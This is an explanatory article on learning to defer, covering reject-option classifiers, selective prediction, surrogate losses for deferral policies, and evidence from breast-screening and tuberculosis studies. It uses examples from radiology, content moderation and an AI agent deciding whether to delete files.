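# Learning to defer: evidence from radiology and content moderation, and its use for high-stakes AI agents

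## What does it mean for an AI system to defer?

An AI system defers when it hands a decision to a person or another system instead of making it. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that decide some cases themselves and defer the rest to a person. A deferral policy is the rule, learned from data or set by hand, that determines which cases to hand over. The recipient, such as a radiologist, a content moderator or the user of a software assistant, is called the expert, which does not imply that the recipient is right. A survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), traces the idea to 1970, when C. K. Chow and Martin Hellman studied classifiers that could decline to answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the version that takes the expert's own mistakes into account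 and called it learning to defer.

Suppose a model assigns a screening mammogram a 12% probability of cancer. The clinic's software can file the image as normal or send it to a radiologist. On a social media platform, a user reports a post as harassment, and a classifier estimates a 70% probability that it breaks the rules. The platform can take the post down immediately or place it in a moderator's queue. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a similar description of moderation on large platforms, where an algorithm filters out what is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks as well as giving answers, can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a user has asked it to free up disk space, and it has found a large folder that probably holds temporary files. It can delete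 the folder or ask the user.

In each case, acting now saves someone's attention but risks a mistake, while deferring uses that attention but may lead to a better decision. The stakes differ, though. The platform can restore a post that it removed wrongly. Deleting a folder that has no backup is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or effort. Classifying a scan that shows cancer as normal can be just as irreversible.

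### Chow's rule

A classifier assigns each case to one of several classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", usually by giving each class a probability and picking the most probable one. A reject option also lets the classifier give no answer. Chow worked out when a classifier should use this option.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs *d*. If the likeliest class has probability *p*, answering with that class has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *d* whatever the truth turns out to be. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, or, rearranged, when

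$$p < 1 - d.$$

At the threshold, predicting and deferring have the same expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of *d* = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. Any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

The cost *d* is also the highest probability of error that the designer will tolerate on any single case, as Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) point out in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*. In medicine, they suggest, *d* should be based on the price of further tests and the harm of delayed treatment, and the designer has to set it beforehand. With two classes, a system with *d* above 1/2 never rejects, because the more likely class has at most a 1/2 probability of being wrong. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that varies from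 case to case. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies a language model backed by a limited pool of human experts, the cost of deferring depends on how busy the experts are.

With *d* at 0.2, the reported post goes to a moderator because 0.7 is below the threshold. The mammogram's likelier class, "no cancer", is above the threshold at 0.88, so the software files it as normal without sending it to a radiologist, despite a 12% chance of cancer. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is plainly bad because the rule in this form treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

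The rule also depends on *p* being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. Some of these errors are hard to detect from the probabilities alone. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the available features do not settle the answer, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers learn only the boundary between classes. Their probabilities can express ambiguity, but a strange image far from the boundary still gets a confident answer. Detecting such cases requires a separate check of how closely they resemble the training data.

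### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Two numbers describe how a system with a reject option performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. If a system gives *C* correct answers and *E* wrong ones out of *N* cases, then, in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026),

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

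A system that rejects every case has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined. Coverage and selective risk are hard to interpret separately, because almost any system can lower its error rate by answering only the easiest cases.

The classifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) made 34 errors on 1,000 brain scans. Alshamlan then withheld every prediction with a confidence below 0.6 or with probability spread too evenly over the classes. This removed 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong. Coverage fell to 98.2%, and selective risk, the error rate on the remaining predictions, fell from 3.4% to 2.24% (22 errors in 982). If all 18 withheld predictions had been wrong, selective risk would have fallen to 1.63%. Alshamlan treats the result as exploratory, partly because there is no record of which data were used to choose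 the thresholds.

Moving the threshold produces a series of such pairs. Plotted with coverage on one axis and selective risk on the other, they form the risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats as the full performance profile of a selective classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on the curve. A designer can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. The best achievable curve comes from ordering cases perfectly, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines as keeping, at every level of coverage, the cases on which the classifier's true chance of being right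 is highest.

Ordering cases well is different from stating accurate probabilities. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model that always understates its confidence can be badly calibrated and still give its errors the lowest confidence.

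Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found that averaging two neural networks worsened calibration but improved selective prediction. On 917 images of cervical cells, the averaged model had a higher calibration error than a single network (0.034 against 0.025) but half the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. It could keep its most confident 72.8% of images without an error, compared with 18.3% for the single network. Albzour and Lam attribute this to averaging pulling confidence towards the middle of the range, which harms calibration, while also diluting confident mistakes made by only one network. They calculated the 72.8% from the test results afterwards, so it doesn't show what threshold would be safe for new patients.

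Which property matters more depends on how the designer sets the threshold. A good ordering of cases is enough if the system should keep 70% of them, but if the designer applies Chow's rule, which derives the threshold from costs, the probabilities themselves must be right.

### From selective prediction to learning to defer

The discussion so far concerns selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and nobody models who handles the remaining cases. Mozannar and Sontag also note that research on selective classification assumes no downstream expert. But when a model rejects a mammogram, a radiologist reads it and is sometimes wrong. In learning to defer, the designer trains the deferral policy on both the model's errors and the expert's errors.

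For a given case, write $p_M$ for the probability that the model is right, $p_E$ for the probability that the expert is right, and *c* for the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Letting the model decide has an expected cost of $1 - p_M$. Deferring costs $(1 - p_E) + c$. The system should therefore defer when

$$p_E - p_M > c.$$

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when review has no cost, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They note that a review cost is easy to add.

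The *d* in Chow's rule stands for the expert's chance of error plus the cost of the review. If the expert is equally reliable on every case, *d* is constant and Chow's rule agrees with this one. Madras and colleagues prove more generally that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is constant. To illustrate why the loss varies, they describe a model for detecting melanoma that performs poorly on the non-pigmented kind. A confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

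Three example mammograms with invented figures show how much the rules can differ. The confidence rule uses Chow's threshold of 0.8, and the comparison rule assumes that a review is 0.02 times as bad as an error.

| Mammogram | Model right | Expert right | Change in expected errors if deferred | Confidence rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 60% | 55% | +0.05 | defer | model decides |
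| Calcium specks | 90% | 97% | −0.07 | model decides | defer |
| Clear image | 99% | 99% | 0 | model decides | model decides |

The model is barely better than chance on the faint shadow, but it should not defer, because the radiologist does worse. The model is confident about the calcium specks, but a radiologist's review would remove most of the remaining risk of error. Deferring them is therefore worthwhile if a review counts as less than 0.07 of an error. On the clear image, the model and the radiologist are both right 99% of the time, so deferring would add a review without reducing the error rate.

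Suppose that a clinic sees 100 images of each kind. Without deferral, the model makes 51 errors on average. The confidence rule sends the faint shadows for review, and the total rises to 56. The comparison rule sends the calcium specks instead, and the total falls to 44. Each rule uses 100 reviews, so their coverage is the same, but selective risk is 5.5% for the confidence rule and 20.5% for the comparison rule. Anyone who judged them by selective risk would therefore choose the confidence rule, which leads to more errors.

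The reversal depends on the shadow being hard for people too. An expert often has information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, and then low confidence may be a decent guide to where help is useful. The designer cannot tell from the model alone which situation applies. Estimating $p_E$ requires records of experts' decisions, and training objectives for deferral are meant to turn those records into a policy.

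### Rare positives

Selective risk is the average error over the cases the system keeps, and in screening nearly all of those are healthy. For example, a system might screen 10,000 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer. If it files 9,000 as normal, including 15 with cancer, and defers the rest, its selective risk is 15 in 9,000, or 0.17%, even though it has missed 30% of the cancers. Software that filed every image as normal would miss every cancer and still have an error rate of only 0.5%.

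Confidence thresholds offer little protection against missed cancers, even when calibration is perfect. A 3% probability of cancer is a 97% probability of no cancer, which counts as high confidence, so the system does not defer the case. About 30 of every 1,000 such cases will be cancers.

Real models show the same pattern. Another of Alshamlan's models, which graded brain tumours as high or low, was right on 74% of image slices but found 9% of the rarer low-grade ones. Calling every slice high-grade would have been right on 79%. In Albzour and Lam's study, the averaged model had a much better risk-coverage curve than the single network. When both had to answer every case, the averaged model made fewer errors overall (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal images (14 against 10). Abnormal images were the majority in that dataset, so rarity does not explain the misses. The area under the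 curve counts a missed abnormality and a false alarm equally, so a model can do better on it while missing more abnormalities.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that combine health records with chest X-rays on 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. One such model had an average calibration error of 2.08 points out of 100, but the error was 49.2 among patients who had the condition in question. This contrast exaggerates the fault, because even a well-calibrated model has a high error when only sick patients are counted. If 100 patients each get a 10% estimate and ten turn out to be ill, the estimate is 90 points off for each of those ten. The model's results when it withheld its uncertain cases are better evidence. Withholding them should have improved its ability to rank patients with a condition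 above patients without it, but its ranking score, averaged over the possible thresholds, fell from 0.739 to 0.705 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some of that drop comes from extreme thresholds that leave hardly any sick patients in the retained group, but Lechuga López and colleagues often saw stagnation or decline at moderate thresholds too.

The direct remedy is to weight the two kinds of error differently. If a missed cancer counts *k* times as much as a false alarm, then filing an image with cancer probability *q* as normal has an expected loss of *kq*, and the system should not do so whenever *kq* exceeds *d*. For the mammogram at 12%, with *d* still at 0.2, any *k* above 1.7 rules out filing it as normal. At *k* = 50, the system may file an image as normal only if the probability of cancer is at most 0.4%.

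## How is a deferral policy trained?

Training starts from a loss that treats the model and the expert as one system. When the system keeps a case, the loss is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the system defers, the loss is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, plus the cost of asking. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the expert's, and let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the policy defers and 0 if it does not. With a fixed cost *c*, the system loss of Mozannar and Sontag is

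$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. The comparison rule, which defers when $p_E - p_M > c$, gives the lowest possible loss. But the designer knows neither probability. Training has to work out from past records which of the two is larger, and for which cases.

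### Why training needs a substitute loss

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss only counts errors, and a tiny change to a weight usually changes no decision, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight.

Simpler models have the same problem. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied two-class tasks in which some linear classifier and linear deferral policy together make no errors. They proved that, even for these tasks, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate appreciably below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear classifier is easy when one exists. Mozannar and colleagues also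 wrote the problem as an integer program that commercial solvers can solve exactly, but it needs two yes-or-no variables for every training case and only works for datasets of moderate size.

The usual way out is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the error count.

### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. A network for a two-class task then has three scores, and a softmax function turns them into positive outputs that sum to 1. The system takes whichever option has the largest output. If $s_y$ is the output for the correct class and $s_\perp$ the output for "defer", the loss on one training case is

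$$-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp .$$

If the expert got the case wrong, the second term is zero, which leaves cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It falls as the output for the correct class rises. If the expert got the case right, raising the output for "defer" also lowers the loss.

Suppose that, among many cases that look the same to the model, 70% belong to class A and 30% to class B, and the expert is right on 90%. The average loss on these cases is

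$$-0.7\log s_A-0.3\log s_B-0.9\log s_\perp .$$

Since the outputs must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when each output is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The weights add up to 1.9, so the best outputs are

$$s_A=\frac{0.7}{1.9}\approx 0.37,\qquad s_B=\frac{0.3}{1.9}\approx 0.16,\qquad s_\perp=\frac{0.9}{1.9}\approx 0.47 .$$

"Defer" has the largest output, so the system defers. This is the right decision when asking is free, because 90% is more than 70%.

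The output for "defer" is not itself the expert's accuracy. At the optimum it equals $p_E/(1+p_E)$, and solving for the accuracy gives

$$p_E=\frac{s_\perp}{1-s_\perp}.$$

In the example, 0.474/0.526 gives back 0.9. An expert's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the output for "defer" should never exceed 0.5, but the softmax doesn't enforce that limit. If a trained network outputs 0.6 for "defer", the formula gives an expert accuracy of 0.6/0.4, or 150%.

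Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the others. For 39.4% of the test images, the network's output implied that the expert's accuracy was above 100%. The decision to defer can still be right when the estimate is impossible, because it depends only on which output is largest. But an impossible estimate is a problem if a doctor is going to read it, or if the designer wants to subtract a review cost from it.

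Verma and Nalisnick fix this with a one-versus-all loss. Each score passes through its own sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and training treats "is this class A?", "is this class B?" and "will the expert be right?" as separate yes-or-no questions. The ideal outputs in the example become 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. On the CIFAR-10 task, estimates of the expert's accuracy had a calibration error of 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the softmax version with its impossible values capped at 100%. Accuracy was about the same or better. However, the class outputs no longer have to sum to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or one class is much more common than the others. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) later kept the softmax but made it asymmetric, so that it gives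 valid estimates of the expert's accuracy.

### Two kinds of consistency

A surrogate is only useful if minimising it leads to good deferral decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is consistent. This means that if the model is flexible enough to represent any function and the data are unlimited, minimising the surrogate gives the same decisions as minimising the system loss. The loss that Madras and colleagues used lacks this property. When Mozannar and Sontag extended it to ten classes and tried it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so deferring looked like the worse option.

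Real models cannot represent every function, and this can change which classifier is best. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two groups of patients. In the first, no straight line separates the sick from the healthy, but the expert diagnoses every patient correctly. In the second, a straight line separates them perfectly. The classifier should fit only the second group, because the expert can handle the first. But the surrogate contains the term $-\log s_y$ for every training case, including those the expert gets right, so the first group also influences how the classifier is trained.

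Realizable consistency is a guarantee against this failure. It requires that, whenever some classifier and policy of the chosen type make no errors, minimising the surrogate also finds a pair that makes none. Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither the extra-class loss nor the one-versus-all loss has this property, and proposed one that does:

$$-2\log\big(s_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,s_\perp\big).$$

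When the expert is right, this loss is zero if the two outputs sum to 1, regardless of how the total is split between them. The network can therefore leave such a case entirely to the expert.

Mozannar and Sontag had already tried a cruder fix in 2020, a parameter α that sets the weight of the classifier's term on cases the expert gets right. In 200 trials with linear models and synthetic data, the surrogate with α = 0 did 6.4 percentage points better on average than a method that estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched that method. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the surrogate is provably consistent only at α = 1, so the best-performing setting, α = 0, lacks that guarantee.

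Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their new loss was also consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is, and found a wider family of losses with the realizable guarantee. Some losses in this family have both guarantees even when the cost of deferring includes more than the expert's errors.

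Both guarantees apply when training finds the exact minimum. Other results limit how much worse the deferral loss can be when it doesn't. For policies that choose among fixed experts, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that if the surrogate loss is within *u* of its minimum, the deferral loss is within $2\sqrt{C_0u}$ of its own, where $C_0$ is the highest possible cost of a decision. With $C_0$ at 1 and *u* at 0.01, the bound still allows 20 extra errors per 100 cases. Getting the surrogate loss close enough to its minimum therefore brings the deferral loss close to its own, but the bound is little help in predicting how a particular trained system will perform.

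### Training on top of a fixed model

The methods so far train the classifier and the deferral policy together, which researchers call one-stage or joint training. In two-stage training, the designer trains the classifier first, freezes it and then trains only the policy. Post-hoc training takes any existing model, keeps it frozen and trains a policy for it.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that joint training can fail badly when asking the expert has a fixed cost. With a cost *c*, the best output for each class under the extra-class loss is proportional to the probability of the class plus *c*. Suppose a task has 100 classes, and the class of one case is certain but the expert gets it wrong. If asking is free, the best output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If *c* is 0.1, the correct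 class gets 1.1/11, or 0.10, and each wrong class gets 0.1/11, or about 0.01. The correct class still has the largest output, so the loss remains consistent, but the margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.09, so a network trained on limited data can easily confuse the classes. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its own training images as the cost rose. The one-versus-all loss has the same weakness.

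Narasimhan and colleagues offer two remedies. The first trains the network with no penalty for asking the expert, then uses it to estimate the model's and the expert's chances of error. The system defers when the model's chance of error is at least as high as the expert's plus the penalty *c*. Since *c* enters only in this comparison, the designer can change it without retraining. The second remedy freezes the classifier and trains only the score for "defer", weighting each record by the penalty that keeping or deferring that case would have incurred. On three image datasets, both remedies beat the joint losses at most levels of deferral, and the advantage was clearest when the system deferred few cases. Both depend on the frozen classifier, whose errors carry over into the final system.

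Joint training, unlike post-hoc training, can reshape the classifier to concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. This matters most for small models. Joint training is often not an option for a large language model, because the company deploying it may be unable to retrain it. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* keeps the language model's way of answering fixed and learns only the deferral policy, using human feedback that arrives late and only for some cases.

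With one expert and no penalty for asking, post-hoc training becomes an ordinary two-class problem. If the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, it makes no difference who decides. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that the policy therefore only has to learn which of the two is right in the remaining cases. This simplifies the task but leaves less usable data. If a model is right 90% of the time and an expert 95%, and their errors are independent, only about 1,400 of 10,000 records carry any information about when to defer.

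The policy must also predict the expert's errors from the information available to the model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies small models that pass hard cases to larger ones, and notes that post-hoc rules may amount to ordinary confidence thresholds when the larger model's outputs are hard to predict. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses two hypothetical reweightings of the data, one towards cases on which the model does well and one towards cases on which the expert does well. The ratio of a case's two weights indicates whether the model or the expert should decide it. Depending on how the designer sets up the reweighting, the method yields either Chow's rule or a rule that accounts for the expert's performance.

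### Several experts

With several experts and no fees, the best rule is to defer to the expert most likely to be right on the case if the model is less likely to be right than that expert. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) extended both the extra-class loss and the one-versus-all loss to this setting and proved that they remain consistent. The extended extra-class (softmax) loss has one "defer" class for each expert.

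Here too, the loss is consistent, but adding experts makes its decisions more sensitive to estimation error. If the earlier example, with class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, has ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, the weights add up to 10. The best output is then 0.07 for class A and 0.09 for each expert. Each expert leads class A by only 0.02, whereas "defer" led by about 0.11 with a single expert, although nothing else about the case has changed. A small estimation error can therefore reverse the decision.

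*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) focuses on this underfitting. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, report that existing losses perform poorly when experts are redundant, suppress specialists in rare kinds of case and get worse as the pool grows. They attribute these problems to treating classes and experts as one set of competing options, so they estimate class probabilities separately from each expert's reliability. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) found multi-expert losses that have both kinds of consistency. For joint training, their proof of realizable consistency covers the mean absolute error, which stays bounded however wrong the network is, but not the usual logarithmic loss.

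The system can also choose what information to send along with a case, as in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. Training it by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information can make it pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. But with exponential losses, the product scores the first expert at 0.60 and the second at 0.40, so the system chooses the second. The first expert scores worse because of the 0.90 option, which the system would never have used.

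### Experts the system has never seen

A policy trained on one radiologist's decisions may be wrong for the colleague who takes over the next shift. The simplest response is to train on the average expert. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, simulated this approach with three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a group of cases on which the model could only guess. The policy made the same decisions whoever was on duty, so it deferred too often to the worst expert and too rarely to the best.

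Tailor and colleagues' method, L2D-Pop, gives the policy a second input, a small set of the current expert's past decisions with the correct answers. A network condenses these into a summary of the expert's abilities. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so the policy can still send a generally weak expert the kind of case that expert handles well. Tailor and colleagues used 50 past decisions for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions, and suggest that a radiologist could supply such decisions by reading a few old scans before a shift. L2D-Pop clearly beat the average-expert policy when the experts had different strengths, and the advantage shrank as they became more alike.

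When an expert had no past decisions on file, the system decided nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, but it is safe only if the model is at least as reliable as the expert on duty.

Expert-agnostic learning to defer (EA-L2D) builds a Bayesian model of expert behaviour that does not depend on the expert's identity. The designer can include prior knowledge about a new expert and needs fewer examples of that expert's decisions. Deferring to experts unlike any in the training group remains difficult. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* traces part of the problem to networks that store an expert's record on each class in a fixed position. Such a network can learn that experts tend to be good at a particular class, such as class 3, when it should learn to defer to experts who are good at the class in question. The paper's proposed architecture removes this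 shortcut by treating the classes as interchangeable.

Alternatively, the policy can keep learning after deployment. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the available experts change, their performance drifts, and the system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Under some technical assumptions, the method's total excess loss after *T* cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average excess loss per case then shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. In more favourable conditions, it takes a hundred times as many. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also concerns experts whose reliability changes, and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) concerns systems that learn to correct an expert's answer.

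### Records of expert decisions

Most of these methods need training cases labeled with both the correct answer and the expert's own decision. Ordinary datasets don't include the expert's decision. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the two labels must be separate, even if both come from people. For a chest X-ray, the correct answer might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert's decision might be the reading of another radiologist working alone. If one person's reading served as both, that person would always appear to be right, and a policy with no penalty for deferring would have no reason to decide any case itself.

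| Approach | What training changes | Expert records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, one expert | Classifier and policy | The expert's decision on each training case |
| Post-hoc, one expert | Policy only | The same, plus the fixed model's outputs |
| Joint, several experts | Classifier and policy | Normally every expert's decision on every training case |
| L2D-Pop | Classifier and a policy that adapts to the expert | Decisions from a sample of experts, then 50 to 140 from each new one |
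| Online | Policy, during use | Feedback on the experts it consults |

The losses for a single expert use only whether the expert was right, so training needs only a record of when the expert was right or wrong, and a second model can fill in missing records. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with crowdworkers' labels for 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict when a typical crowdworker would be wrong, and used its predictions for 50,000 more images. The system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated crowdworker alone and 95.1% for the method that estimates confidence separately. But it deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the confidence method. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) applies a similar idea when the experts change, generating artificial decisions from a few real ones.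 *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) also handles missing expert decisions during training, and controls how the work is divided among the experts.

Because real records are expensive, most of the experiments described here used simulated experts. The experts in Narasimhan and colleagues' image tests were neural networks, some trained on only part of the classes. Verma and Nalisnick's skin-lesion expert was a network that was also given details such as the patient's age. Tailor and colleagues used rules to define all their experts. Mozannar and Sontag did the same for chest X-rays and offensive tweets. Their most realistic expert was the typical crowdworker, whose answers they drew at random from the labels that about 50 people had given each image.

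Simulating an expert lets researchers vary the expert's skill and check whether the policy responds correctly, but it also tends to make the problem easier. In Mozannar and Sontag's main CIFAR-10 test, the expert was right on every image in some classes and guessed among all ten classes on the rest, where its accuracy was therefore 10%. A policy can do well with such an expert just by recognising the class. The simulated crowdworker, labelling images from the same collection, was right on 91.0% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses. Because such differences are small, knowing the class helps little in deciding when to defer, and the policy has to predict which particular cats people will get wrong.

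## What has deferral achieved in radiology?

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal exams. Software that could safely decide some of these exams would free radiologists for other work. The studies judge safety mainly by sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening finds), specificity (the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears) and the recall rate (the share of all women called back for further tests).

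### Simulations on past exams

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a post-hoc deferral policy for diagnostic models that a hospital cannot retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues trained it using only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis from each past case (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; journal version 2023). CoDoC does not process the image, so it treats two images with the same score alike.

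Suppose the AI's score *z* is high enough to count as a cancer. The AI and the clinicians then disagree only if the clinicians cleared the woman. Keeping the AI's decision finds an extra cancer if she has one and causes a false alarm if she doesn't. Let $f_1(z)$ be how common this combination of score and clearance is among women with cancer, and $f_0(z)$ how common it is among women without. If sensitivity has weight λ and specificity has weight 1 − λ, the system should keep the case when

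$$\lambda f_1(z) > (1-\lambda) f_0(z)$$

and defer it otherwise. A mirror-image comparison covers low scores, where the two disagree only if the clinicians recalled the woman. This is the comparison rule from the first section, with separate weights for the two kinds of error and the score as the only information about the case.

Because cancers are rare, the counts at any one score are tiny, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. On the large British dataset, smoothing gave almost the same results as searching for the best cut-offs. Smoothing did better than searching on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

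The British test covered 25,856 women at two screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading had found 67.6% of these cancers, with a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC decided some exams and deferred the rest to double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity 96.9%. Dvijotham and colleagues report this as 25% fewer false positives, although the false-positive rate calculated from the rounded specificities fell by about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1%. Clinicians' workload fell by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. At a setting that favoured sensitivity, the combined system found 71.0% of the cancers, with a specificity of 95.1%.

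The tuberculosis results were more mixed. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and a genetic test of sputum showed who had the disease. All five systems did better than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to a radiologist still raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with little change in sensitivity, but it did not help the two best systems. Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any policy based on the AI's score could have helped those two. They let the policy defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases, which would normally overstate its performance. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it introduces deferral.

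The study simulated every workflow. It used decisions that clinicians had made in ordinary practice, where they read every image, and assumed they would decide the same way if they received only the deferred ones. Google funded the research, and most of the team worked there or at its subsidiary DeepMind.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated decision referral, in which AI classifies exams when its confidence is high and refers the rest to radiologists. The model gives each exam a score from 0 to 1, and the designer sets two thresholds. The model classifies exams below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. In the main configuration, about 3% of the cancers in the tuning data fell below the lower threshold, and about 2% of the normal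 exams fell above the upper one.

On exams from two German sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone was worse than a single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. Decision referral with the same AI beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points of sensitivity and 1.0 point of specificity, and the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of the exams without help. The AI was more accurate on the exams it decided, which were those with very high or very low scores. Among these, a randomly chosen cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen normal exam 98.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% among all exams.

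The thresholds determine whether deferral improves sensitivity or specificity. One pair raised sensitivity by 6.1 points but lowered specificity by 2.4 points, with 44.5% of exams correctly cleared. Another pair cleared 73.8% and raised specificity by 2.5 points, with sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's.

Double reading had found every cancer in the test set, so the radiologist's 87.2% is the share of those cancers that one reader working alone would have caught. The set included no cancers that both readers had missed, so the test could not show whether the AI would catch them. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, right or wrong. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, funded the study.

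Both of these systems treat an extreme score as a sign of certainty, but neural networks are often overconfident. HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands therefore tested eight measures of uncertainty. They used 41,469 exams from the Dutch screening programme, half to set the thresholds and half to evaluate the result. They chose the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region of the image, which is highest when that probability is close to 50%.

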